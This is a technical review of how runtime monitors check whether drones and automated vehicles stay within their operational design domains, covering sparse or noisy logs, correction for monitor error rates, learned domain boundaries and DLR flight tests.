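Ghosh and André tested the method on an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. Their model has three variables: the speeds of both cars and the distance between them, which must stay above 0.5 m. The log contained 281 of the 2,000 time steps, or 14 per cent. The software took 28.54 seconds to conclude that the run was safe. In four other runs, the logger recorded each step with a probability of 20 or 40 per cent, and the analysis took between 16.5 and 20.84 seconds. The sparser logs took longer to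 analyse because they needed more refinement.

For the same 2,000 steps, an online version used only 50 samples but took 124.46 seconds. It sampled only when a violation was possible at the next step according to the model. An analyst with a finished log can't choose when to sample, and this can affect the verdict. In a simulation of automated anaesthesia, the offline algorithm had 115 samples from 2,000 steps and wrongly reported "unsafe" at the 35th, while the online version used 84 samples to show that the run was safe.

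The aircraft test added uncertain timestamps. A simulated aircraft circles an object and sends its position over a network with delays, and its position along one axis must stay between −49.5 and 11. None of the logs in this table contains an unsafe sample:

| Probability of logging a step | Maximum delay (time units) | Verdict | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | safe | 31.61 s |
| 10% | 10 | safe | 48.39 s |
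| 7% | 2 | safe | 48.38 s |
| 7% | 6 | safe | 56.48 s |
| 7% | 8 | unsafe | 4.97 s |
| 5% | 2 | safe | 111.6 s |
| 5% | 10 | unsafe | 2.33 s |

Ghosh and André treat the two "unsafe" verdicts as false alarms. Both came quickly because the algorithm stops at the first possible violation. The results show that sparse logs and long delays can cause false alarms, but seven runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The one aircraft log with a real violation included an unsafe sample, so an ordinary trigger would also have found the violation. Ghosh and André prove that the method also catches violations at missing time steps, provided the model holds. The model always held in the tests because they generated the logs from it.

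A tool called MoULDyS carries out these checks. *MoULDyS* (Ghosh and André, 2023) describes it as a prototype and reports that it can process five variables over 2,000 steps with 300 samples in under 2.5 minutes on a laptop. The tool outputs either "safe" or "possibly-unsafe", and the second label describes the "unsafe" verdicts above more accurately. The algorithm stops at the first possible violation, so it gives one verdict per log and would need changes to count episodes.

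These false alarms can also distort comparisons between fleets. If one fleet logs its height every second and another every ten seconds, the second will have more possible violations even if both fly identically. An analyst can check for this by keeping only every tenth sample from the denser logs and running the comparison again.

### Inside, outside and unknown

The right verdict is "unknown" when a gap in the log may hide a violation. The same applies when a signal is missing for a whole flight, unless another condition fails. For example, a drone at 80 m, above its altitude limit, is outside its ODD even without a rain reading. If the drone is at 35 m, within the limit, the verdict depends on the rain, so it is "unknown" without a reading.

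Waiting for more data resolves only some unknown verdicts. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that live monitors can be unable to decide because they have only the beginning of a run. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds a separate verdict, "undefined", for cases that depend on information the monitor cannot see. A finished log shows how the run continued, but a log from a drone without a rain gauge still contains no rain readings.

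A missing value doesn't always make the verdict unknown. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) gives an example in which the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor keeps a running total by adding each new reading and subtracting the one from three steps before. If it stores only ranges, the total after the third reading is 10 to 14. Adding 7 and subtracting the missing reading then gives 12 to 20, so the verdict is unknown. The paper's symbolic monitor stores the missing reading as a variable, so subtracting it cancels the earlier addition and gives a total of exactly 16, which is a violation.

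They also tested the monitor on logs of two real test drives, to check whether each trip met the conditions for a valid emissions test. It still reached the correct verdict for both when 20 per cent of the samples were uncertain by up to 7 per cent. When they removed readings completely, it could not reach a certain verdict, because a missing speed could have been arbitrarily high. Once they added the assumption that values such as speed and altitude change little from one sample to the next, it reached the correct verdict with up to 4 per cent of the inputs missing.

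Some stretches of the logs will stay unknown, and the analyst has to decide how to count them. Suppose a fleet's logs cover 1,000 hours, of which 760 are inside the ODD, 40 are outside, and 200 are unknown because a visibility sensor failed.

| Treatment of the unknown hours | Calculation | Share of time outside |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as inside | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Leave them out | 40 ÷ 800 | 5% |
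| Count them as outside | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |

Counting unknown hours as inside the operational design domain gives the lowest violation rate the data allow. It also rewards poor logging, because the measured rate falls each time a sensor fails during a violation.

Leaving out the unknown hours is reasonable if the sensor fails at random. If it fails mostly in heavy fog, the missing hours are likely to be violations. If half of them are outside the domain, the true share is 140 ÷ 1,000, or 14 per cent, nearly three times the 5 per cent calculated from the known hours. The analyst should report the range from 4 to 24 per cent and then try to narrow it, for instance by checking weather records for a sample of the 200 unknown hours.

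### Readings close to a limit

A drone that cruises at 49 m stays inside an ODD with a 50 m altitude limit. If its altimeter has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, about 16% of readings will be above 50 m. Ignoring episodes shorter than a minimum duration removes most of these false violations when the errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the altimeter reads 2 m too high for the whole flight.

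Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, therefore split the error into two parts:

measured value = true value + constant offset + random error

The offset is unknown but stays the same throughout the log, while the random error can differ at every sample. This lets an offline check find violations that no single reading proves. Suppose the drone's altimeter can have an offset of up to 2 m and a random error of up to 0.5 m, each in either direction. The ODD allows 20 to 50 m, and the log contains a reading of 51 m and a later one of 19 m. Either reading alone could come from a drone inside its limits. But the drone was inside them at the first reading only if the offset makes the altimeter read at least 0.5 m too high, and at the second only if the offset makes it read at least 0.5 m too low. A constant offset can't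 do both, so the drone must have left its ODD at least once, although the analyst can't tell when.

Finkbeiner and colleagues simulated a warehouse robot that must stay within a marked area. Their online monitor judges each time step separately and reports a violation only if more than 65 per cent of the range of possible positions lies beyond a boundary. It reported no violation, but the offline check showed that two of the recorded points could not both be inside the area under any single offset, so the robot must have left it.

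The offline check runs a solver on the whole log to search for true values that fit all the measurements without a violation. The solver didn't finish within an hour on a real driving log of about 5,500 events, so the team timed it on the first 200. An analyst can also run the check on a short extract around the readings closest to a limit. If no violation-free values fit the extract, none can fit the full log, so a violation is certain. The full log may still contain a violation even if the solver finds such values for the extract.

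The same driving log shows that noise matters more when values are close to a limit. One condition allowed the car to exceed 145 km/h for at most 3 per cent of its motorway driving time. The log contains many speeds near 140 km/h, so even a little added noise could make the online monitor reject a valid trip. The monitor gave the expected verdict at most other low noise levels. The same problem arises when operators run their vehicles close to ODD limits, so any report of the share of time spent outside the ODD should also give the share spent within one measurement error of a limit.

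### Correcting for the monitor's own errors

For conditions such as fog, the monitor is often a classifier or a vision-language model that labels camera images, and some of its labels will be wrong. Two numbers describe how often:

- Sensitivity is the share of hours truly outside the ODD that the monitor flags.
- Specificity is the share of hours truly inside the ODD that it leaves unflagged.

The flagged hours are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

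flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the monitor flags 5 per cent of hours, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The true share is then 0.02 ÷ 0.87, or about 2.3 per cent, less than half of what the monitor reported. For 1,000 hours the numbers are:

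| | Truly outside | Truly inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20.7 | 29.3 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 2.3 | 947.7 | 950 |
| Total | 23 | 977 | 1,000 |

Only 20.7 of the 50 flagged hours, about 41 per cent, are real violations. The monitor wrongly flags only 3 per cent of the hours inside the ODD, but there are so many of these hours that the false alarms outnumber the real violations it finds.

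False alarms also make the link between violations and performance look weaker than it is. Suppose the person detector misses somebody in 20 per cent of hours outside its ODD and in 5 per cent of hours inside. An analyst who compares flagged with unflagged hours will find misses in about 11 per cent of the flagged hours and 5 per cent of the rest. The analyst would then estimate that the detector is about twice as likely to miss someone outside its ODD, when it is actually four times as likely.

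The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. With a specificity of 0.99, the same 5 per cent of flagged hours gives a true share of 4.5 per cent. With 0.95 it gives zero, and with 0.94 it gives a negative number, which is impossible. If reviewers check 200 hours inside the ODD and find six false alarms, they estimate a specificity of 0.97. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.99, so the true share could be anything from zero to about 4.5 per cent.

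Error rates can also vary with the weather. For example, two fleets might each spend 2 per cent of their time outside the ODD and use a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90. The monitor's specificity is 0.97 in dry weather, but water on the lens lowers it to 0.90 in rain. The monitor flags 4.7 per cent of hours for the fleet that drives in a dry region and 11.6 per cent for the fleet that drives in constant rain. If the analyst corrects both figures with the dry-weather error rates, the estimate is the correct 2 per cent for the dry fleet but 9.9 per cent for the rainy one. The analyst can avoid this by measuring the error rates separately for each kind of weather, which requires enough reviewed hours of each.

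Correcting the violation count for the monitor's sensitivity also doesn't fix the performance comparison when the monitor shares a sensor with the component it checks. Suppose a person detector runs for 20 hours outside its ODD. For ten of those hours the camera lens is fogged, the detector misses people in every hour, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, flags none of them. In the other ten hours the lens is clear, the monitor flags every hour, and the detector misses someone in one. The detector failed in 11 of the 20 hours, but the flagged hours give a failure rate of 1 in 10. Adjusting for a sensitivity of 0.5 gives the right total of 20 hours outside the ODD, but it doesn't show that the detector failed in all ten unflagged hours. Finding that out requires an independent source, such as a second camera or a weather station.

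### Logs without any violation

A log with no violation doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each of n hours has the same independent probability p of containing a violation, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 hours without a detected violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3 per cent of hours. If the monitor detects only 90 per cent of violations, dividing by this sensitivity raises the bound to about 0.33 per cent.

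The formula requires independent observations, but neighbouring samples in a log are not independent. If a drone is at 35 m now, it will almost certainly be inside its height limits a second from now. Ten hours of flight at one sample per second give 36,000 samples, so the formula would put the upper bound at 3 ÷ 36,000, or 0.008 per cent of the time, which is far too low.

A better calculation counts the starts of violations. If violations begin independently of each other, seeing none in ten hours bounds their rate at about three per ten hours, at the same 95 per cent level. Multiplying this rate by the average length of a violation gives a bound on the share of time spent in violation. If violations last 40 seconds on average, the bound is 3 × 40 ÷ 36,000, or 0.33 per cent, which is 40 times the naive figure. The average length has to come from other flights, because this log contains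 no violation to measure.

Violations may also cluster by day. If the drone flew all ten hours on one calm day, the log provides almost no evidence about wind or fog, however many samples it has. In a log with violations, a 40-second excursion gives 40 samples outside the ODD but is only one event, so confidence intervals that treat the samples as independent are too narrow. Analysts can get more realistic intervals by resampling whole flights or whole days.

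### Records that leave out the type of error

An accurate count of errors can still mislead if the log doesn't show their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows an automated vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. Some logs record that the monitor was wrong but not whether the error was a false positive (an unnecessary intervention) or a false negative (a missed danger).

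In their model, each decision is a false positive with probability P and a false negative with probability Q, and is otherwise correct. P and Q are shares of all decisions, unlike sensitivity and specificity, which are shares of the cases truly outside or inside. For n decisions with k₁ false positives and k₂ false negatives, the probability of a particular record is

P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

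If the record contains only the total number of errors k, this becomes

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

An illustrative log has 50,000 decisions from similar driving conditions, with two false positives and two false negatives. A less detailed version would contain 49,996 correct decisions and four errors.

Salako and Muhammad then ask how confident an assessor can be that P + Q is below a required bound. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which is hard to justify because it assigns a probability to every possible combination of P and Q. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that the assessor can support with evidence, such as 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets its design target. Its result is the lowest confidence in the bound that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives after it is updated with the data.

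In the example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and needs 95 per cent confidence in the required bound. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log records error types. If the monitor makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and the log records its type, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. If the type is missing, the calculated number is about a thousandth of that.

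These figures assume that the assessor can rule out a zero probability for either type of error. Without that assumption, a single error of known type reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Under one prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, a good monitor never intervenes unnecessarily and only occasionally misses a danger, so an unnecessary intervention in the log means the monitor can't be good. If the log doesn't give the error's type, the monitor could still be good, because the error could have been a missed danger.

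An assessor with the poorer record therefore ends up more confident, even though the method is meant to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of error types and use the lowest. For two errors of unknown type, the possible combinations are two false positives, one false positive and one false negative, or two false negatives.

The paper also models the case where the outcome of one decision can depend on the one before. Confidence then rises at first with each success but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors can also come from an unreliable monitor in persistently easy conditions. The numbers in all these examples are illustrative and don't come from real vehicles, and the model assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Still, the paper establishes that leaving out the type of error can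 make a safety claim too optimistic. Reviewers who check an ODD monitor against images should therefore record false alarms and missed violations separately.

### What a replay cannot show

Open-loop replay feeds recorded data to software whose outputs can't change the recording. It is an inexpensive way to try a new ODD monitor on old logs. Suppose a truck kept driving through heavy snow because its old monitor failed to detect the snow. In the replay, the new monitor raises an alarm 1.5 seconds after the snow begins. On the road, the truck would have started to brake at that point, but all the later images in the log come from a truck that kept going. The replay therefore shows when the first alarm would have come, but not whether the truck would have reached the hard shoulder or whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

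A violation count from a replay could be too high or too low for the new system, because the recorded flight doesn't change. If engineers replay the drone's log with a new height limiter, the recorded height still rises to 80 m and stays there for 40 seconds. In a real flight, the limiter might have ended the climb at 51 m. The lower flight path might also have taken the drone into smoke that it had passed above, causing a violation that isn't in the log.

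The same problem affects measurements of a monitor's error rates. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. The rest of the log shows whether the monitor was right to allow a movement, provided nothing else intervened, but if the monitor itself intervened, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The sensitivity and specificity of a monitor that acts on the vehicle therefore depend on these reconstructions, which are needed to tell correct interventions from false positives.

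In simulation, researchers can run the same situation with and without the monitor. Salako and Muhammad cite Terrosi and others, who recorded simulated runs of a controller and repeated them with a safety monitor switched on. For vehicles on public roads, they cite Schwall and others, who constructed the paths that automated vehicles would otherwise have taken and modelled how other road users might have reacted. The log can't contain reactions to a manoeuvre that didn't happen, so those results depend on the model of the other road users.

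## Simulation studies that learn the boundary from recorded runs

A simulator can run the same situation thousands of times and record everything that happens, including what no real sensor would measure. Some researchers use these records to learn where a system works, because a written ODD can include conditions that the log doesn't record, such as smoke when a drone has no smoke detector. A written ODD can also put the boundary in the wrong place, for example by excluding heights at which the drone's person detector works well. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, add that engineers often formalise only part of a complex system's ODD and leave the rest implicit in the dataset they collect.

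The domain that a program learns from recorded runs can be called a learned domain. The studies also call it an ODD, but it may depend on where the system failed, whereas engineers choose a written ODD before the system runs.

### Domains defined by observable signals

Hazem Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and others developed a method for learning domains that a monitor can check from the signals available to it. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates their definition and tests a variation of the method on simulated cars. The definition needs a requirement φ, such as "the car does not hit anything", and a prediction horizon of d steps:

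D = { σ : for every run τ with obs(τ) = σ and every continuation τ′ of d steps, τ followed by τ′ meets φ }

Here τ is everything that has happened in the run so far, and obs(τ) is the part that the monitor can observe. A sequence of observations σ is inside the domain only if no run τ with obs(τ) = σ can break the requirement within d steps. Suppose a car's sensors give the same readings on a dry road and an icy one, and the car can crash within d steps on the icy road but not on the dry one. Both situations are then outside the domain, because the monitor can't tell them apart. Adding an ice sensor would bring the dry road inside the domain, even though the car would drive no better.

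Nobody can list every possible run, so the method approximates D with a classifier. In Cluitmans's version it works like this:

1. Describe a traffic scenario in Scenic, a programming language that generates many random variants of a scene, and simulate 2,000 runs.
2. Cut each run into windows of five time steps that contain only observable signals. Label each window by whether the requirement holds ten steps, or one second, later.
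3. Train a decision tree on the labelled windows. The tree is a series of yes/no questions about the signals, so a person can read it.
4. Simulate new runs with the tree as a live monitor. The car brakes when the tree raises an alarm.
5. Collect the counterexamples, which are windows where the tree was wrong. Add them to the data, train a new tree and go back to step 4.

Torfah and Seshia's group also used VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI systems, to generate data, while Cluitmans used Scenic alone.

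The labels in step 2 don't quite match the definition. A window is outside D if even one in 1,000 of its possible continuations ends in a crash. But each simulated run supplies only one continuation, so about 999 of 1,000 such windows are labeled "safe", and the tree will probably place them inside D. Cluitmans considers it acceptable in practice to let a car continue at a risk that low. The tree therefore learns where crashes are likely, and its boundary is weaker than one that rules them out.

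### Three tests with a parked car

In each of Cluitmans's scenarios, one car drives near a parked car and must not hit it. The tree's basic signals are the distances from the moving car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast each distance changes, and the steering angle. Cluitmans ran 50 training cycles per scenario and measured the share of runs with a crash and the share with at least one alarm.

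| Scenario | Runs with a crash | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The cars crash if and only if they are in the same lane, and the tree gets a "same lane" signal | None in any cycle | Stable |
| The cars start in random lanes, and there is no "same lane" signal | Almost 0% after about 20 cycles | Fairly stable |
| The car pulls out of a parking space behind the parked car | Relatively few | Almost 100% in some cycles |

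In the first scenario, the tree needed only one test, whether the cars were in the same lane. The second scenario lacked that signal, and its first tree had 133 nodes and its last had 213, too many for Cluitmans to print legibly. The missing signal explains only part of the difference in size, because the second scenario was also harder: the car could change lanes by accident. But when a log lacks the relevant column, the tree has to piece the condition together from other columns, which can make the boundary hard to read.

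In the third scenario, more training made the monitor worse. Crashes and alarms were both fairly rare in the early cycles, but later trees raised an alarm in nearly every run, so a car with that monitor would rarely leave its parking space. Cluitmans attributes the increase in alarms to the tree overfitting to details of the crashes in its training data.

He couldn't count the false alarms, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether the car would have been safe without braking. Rerunning the simulation without the monitor didn't help, because the car's behaviour depended on random numbers and braking changed how many the simulator drew. The two runs therefore couldn't be compared from the second scene onwards. A simulator that fixes the random numbers for each run in advance would avoid this.

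### Several trees, or a model of what the monitor cannot see

Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023) replace the single monitor with a group in *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*. According to Cluitmans, they train several decision trees on Scenic simulations and combine the outputs either by majority vote or with a multi-armed bandit, which picks the action with the least risk. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that learns from results which option to choose.

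Voting helps when the trees are wrong in different windows. If three trees are each wrong in 10 per cent of windows, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent. If all three are wrong in the same windows, the majority is still wrong in 10 per cent. Trees that lack the same signal, such as ice on the road, tend to fail together, so an ensemble is better at reducing overfitting than at making up for signals missing from the log.

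Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn monitors for an ensemble of machine-learning controllers. A monitor can choose the controller that suits the current conditions instead of only stopping the system.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, argue that classifiers trained only on observations need a lot of data and often have low accuracy. They instead learn a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between states that the monitor can't observe directly, and each state produces certain observations. In one of their examples, an aircraft approaches a runway with vehicles on the ground. The monitor receives only the camera system's estimates of the vehicles' positions, but the risk of a collision depends on their actual positions.

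The simulated runs don't determine the exact probability of moving from one state to another, so the model stores a range for each probability. The monitor reports the highest risk these ranges allow. For example, if the risk of a vehicle coming too close is between 10 and 30 per cent, the monitor reports 30 per cent, and the aircraft aborts its landing if the alarm threshold is 25 per cent. Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never reports less than the ideal risk estimate as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. They also report that it is safer and more accurate than classifiers given the same amount of data.

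The method requires training runs that contain the true states, such as the vehicles' actual positions, and it requires engineers to know which transitions between states are possible. Both requirements are easier to meet with a simulator than with real logs.

### Updating the domain of a feature in service

*Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2024) deals with features that change after release. Updating a learned component can move the boundary of the conditions in which a feature works, so the ODD may need updating too. The method searches for the operating conditions in which the feature meets its requirements, using "fuzzy behavior oracles" to judge its behaviour. In software testing, an oracle decides whether a program behaved correctly. A fuzzy oracle can grade behaviour by degree, so a lane change that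 leaves slightly too little room can be judged less severely than one that nearly causes a crash.

The method describes conditions in terms people can understand and generates conditional ODD statements semi-automatically. Salvi and colleagues tried it on a lane change assistant and report a 55 per cent improvement in "scalability", which allowed the feature to operate in a broader ODD. This figure describes the extension of the ODD and does not measure how often the assistant failed inside the new boundary compared with outside.

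Changes to the boundary also make violation counts harder to compare over time. If an update in June adds light rain to the ODD, a drive in light rain is a violation in May but not in July. The violation rate can fall even if the feature and the weather stay the same. To compare the two months, an analyst has to check both sets of logs against the same version of the ODD and separately report which version was in force each month.

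### A boundary drawn around the data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the boundary around recorded conditions without asking whether the system succeeded in them. Each recorded condition, for instance a combination of height and speed, becomes an anchor point xᵢ. The closeness of a new condition x to that anchor is

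αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ) )

which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls. The closeness to the whole set of anchors is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and x is inside the learned domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

Suppose a drone has only two anchors, each with a width of 2 m, at heights of 30 and 34 m. At 32 m, the value for each anchor is exp(−½) = 0.61, which gives α = 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. At 40 m, α is only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the drone is inside its learned domain at 32 m and outside at 40 m.

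The software, autoSAFE, first merges records that differ by less than the recording's resolution. Without this step, a drone that hovers for ten minutes would add thousands of copies of one condition and distort the boundary. The software then sets the widths from the typical distance between neighbouring anchors and makes them narrower for isolated anchors. If engineers supply records known to be outside the boundary, it reduces the influence of nearby anchors until all of those records have a low enough value.

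The software chooses the threshold using records set aside beforehand. With 99 such records and a 10 per cent limit on wrongly excluded conditions, it takes the tenth-lowest value. At most 10 per cent of future conditions from inside the domain should then fall below the threshold, provided they come from the same kind of operation as the 99 records. The method gives no similar guarantee for conditions that the boundary wrongly includes.

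Christensen and colleagues compared autoSAFE with standard methods on artificial domains with known boundaries. This table shows some of their results with 1,000 anchors. A score of 1 means the method ranks every point inside the domain above every point outside it.

| Method | Ring | Two separate discs | Banana shape | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoSAFE | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
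| Gaussian mixture model | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell curves, scored higher than autoSAFE on all four. Christensen and colleagues argue for autoSAFE because the same records always produce the same boundary, whatever order they arrive in, which matters to a certification authority. They don't claim that it estimates density better than other methods. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data, did badly because it fills in the space between the two discs.

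The larger test used states recorded for VCAS and HCAS, the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier research had defined an ODD for each, so the team could check the learned boundary against that ODD with a million test points per system.

| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
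| Points labelled "inside" that were inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Points inside that got the label "inside" | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The first three rows look good, but the last is a problem for anyone counting violations. These figures imply that, for each system, only about 40 per cent of the points labelled "outside" were outside the known ODD. The rest were permitted conditions that were not close to any recorded state. This doesn't contradict the 10 per cent budget, which applies to future records from the same operation, because the test points also covered parts of the ODD that the operation never visited. Similarly, a drone flying at a permitted height that was absent from the earlier records would be falsely reported as violating its ODD.

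Labelled examples from outside the operational design domain made the learned boundary more accurate. In one test, the team excluded VCAS states with a vertical separation of at most 300 feet and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7 per cent of new points from that region, and autoSAFE included 4.2 per cent. Adding the excluded records as input reduced autoSAFE's figure to 0.55 per cent, but this requires knowing which records to exclude.

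### Whether the link to failure is built in

The main objection to learned domains is that "outside the domain" can come to mean "where the system failed". The same objection applies to an ODD that developers redraw around known failures. Suppose a drone's detector fails at random in 20 of 200 simulated flights. A large enough decision tree can find combinations of height, speed and tilt that isolate those 20 flights. On the training data, the failure rate is then 100 per cent outside the learned domain and zero inside, although none of the three signals is related to the failures.

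Testing the tree on new runs reveals this. If it puts 100 of 1,000 new flights outside the boundary, about 10 of those will fail, as will about 90 of the 900 inside, so both failure rates are about 10 per cent. The analyst has to hold out whole flights for this test, because neighbouring five-step windows share four steps and a random split of windows would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. The boundary must also stay fixed during the test. If a developer tries 50 trees on the same held-out flights and keeps the best, that tree's result will be too good, and the developer will have to test it again on another set of new flights.

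Cluitmans meets both conditions because he finalised each tree before simulating the 2,000 runs that tested it. His low crash rates in the first two scenarios therefore can't come from memorised runs. They don't give a failure rate outside the domain, though, because the car braked whenever the tree classified it as outside. A silent monitor, which records its alarms and lets the car drive on, would supply that rate, and in a simulator the crashes would harm no one.

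Christensen and colleagues also tested on new points and compared their boundary with domains that others had specified or that they had defined mathematically. The objection mostly doesn't apply to them, because their boundary depends on which conditions were recorded, regardless of whether the system succeeded. They acknowledge that unsafe conditions therefore stay inside the boundary if they occur in the records. The boundary could still depend on failure if engineers choose the "outside" records because the system failed there. The tests measure how well the software recovers a boundary, but not whether collision avoidance works worse beyond it.

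The objection applies most strongly to the method of Salvi and colleagues, which looks for conditions where the feature meets its requirements. The monitor ensembles of Torfah and colleagues also depend on labelled successes and failures. For both, the useful evidence is how well a fixed boundary predicts failures in later runs.

Predicting failures well on new runs does not establish that a system performs worse outside its written ODD. Suppose 40 per cent of new runs fail outside a learned domain and 2 per cent fail inside it. The classifier predicts failure well, but its boundary was fitted to separate failures from successes. The detector's failures may have little to do with an engineer's limit of 50 m, which was not fitted to them. To test the written limit, a researcher could simulate the same 500 scenes at 35 m and at 80 m, with the same people, light and smoke, and compare the number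 of misses. None of these studies reports such an experiment, so they support the claim that observable signals can predict some failures but do not show how much worse a system performs outside its written ODD.

### From the simulator to a real log

A boundary learned in simulation can be wrong for real logs in ways that new runs from the same simulator can't reveal, because the simulator's errors affect both the boundary and the test. Cluitmans simulated distance sensors that covered 360 degrees, in scenes with only two cars. Colliding cars at first passed through each other, so some windows during a crash were labeled "safe" because the cars had separated again ten steps later. He fixed this by making the car stop on contact.

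Whoever writes a scenario also decides how often danger occurs. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of coming crashes and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe runs. If half the simulated runs end in a crash, 98 per cent of alarms are correct. If one real drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 200 is correct, with the same error rates. Simulated runs can help estimate the error rates, but the frequency of violations has to be estimated from real operation.

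Christensen and colleagues note that they haven't evaluated their method on mislabeled records or on data that shift between development and operation. Both are likely in real logs, which people have to label because there is no simulator to do it automatically. To check whether a learned boundary still works, an analyst can hold it fixed, run it on logs from real flights or drives, and have people judge how the system performed without seeing the boundary's results.

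## Flight tests and replayed flight logs

Engineers can deliberately break the limits of a written ODD during a test flight and count the system's mistakes. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) did this near Cochstedt in October 2022 as part of its HorizonUAM project. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, and mannequins stood in for the people it had to detect before landing.

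### Six flights outside the domain

The team set separate limits for the whole aircraft and for the person detector:

| | OD of the aircraft | ODD of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45 to +45 degrees | −10 to +10 degrees |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | four partly overlapping geofences on the airfield |

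A geofence is a virtual boundary on the map. The OD also requires daylight and good weather. Inside the geofences, the ground looks much the same everywhere, so people are easier to find there than among trees, cars and houses.

Torens and colleagues based the ODD on the available training data and on engineering judgement. They chose the speed range because the drone regularly flies at up to 10 m/s and the first pictures were clear. The angle range was a first estimate of how far the airframe tilts when it speeds up or brakes. They did not fit these limits to the detector's failures in the campaign, so a drop in performance outside them is not a result of how the limits were chosen, as it can be when a boundary is learned from failures.

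To check height, the monitor subtracts the terrain elevation at the drone's position from the drone's satellite altitude. This avoids the error that a hill causes when a monitor measures height from the take-off point.

Every flight used the same waypoint coordinates:

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Relation to the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | vertical | inside |
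| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m on the last leg | 5 m/s | vertical | inside, at the lower height limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | vertical | too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | vertical | too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | vertical | too low |
| 9 | 40 m | 5 m/s | tilted 45 degrees forward | wrong angle |
| 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | tilted 45 degrees backward | wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | vertical | too low and too fast |
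| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | vertical, tape on the lens | inside the height, speed and angle limits, but blurred |

All twelve flight plans were within the aircraft's OD, and six violated the detector's ODD. Flight 1 had no mannequins, so it could produce false detections but no misses. A power problem ended flight 7 after two minutes.

### Detection rates inside and outside

The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 of them at random and drew boxes by hand around the 684 mannequins they contained. A detection counted as correct if its box and a hand-drawn box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the mannequins that it found.

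| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

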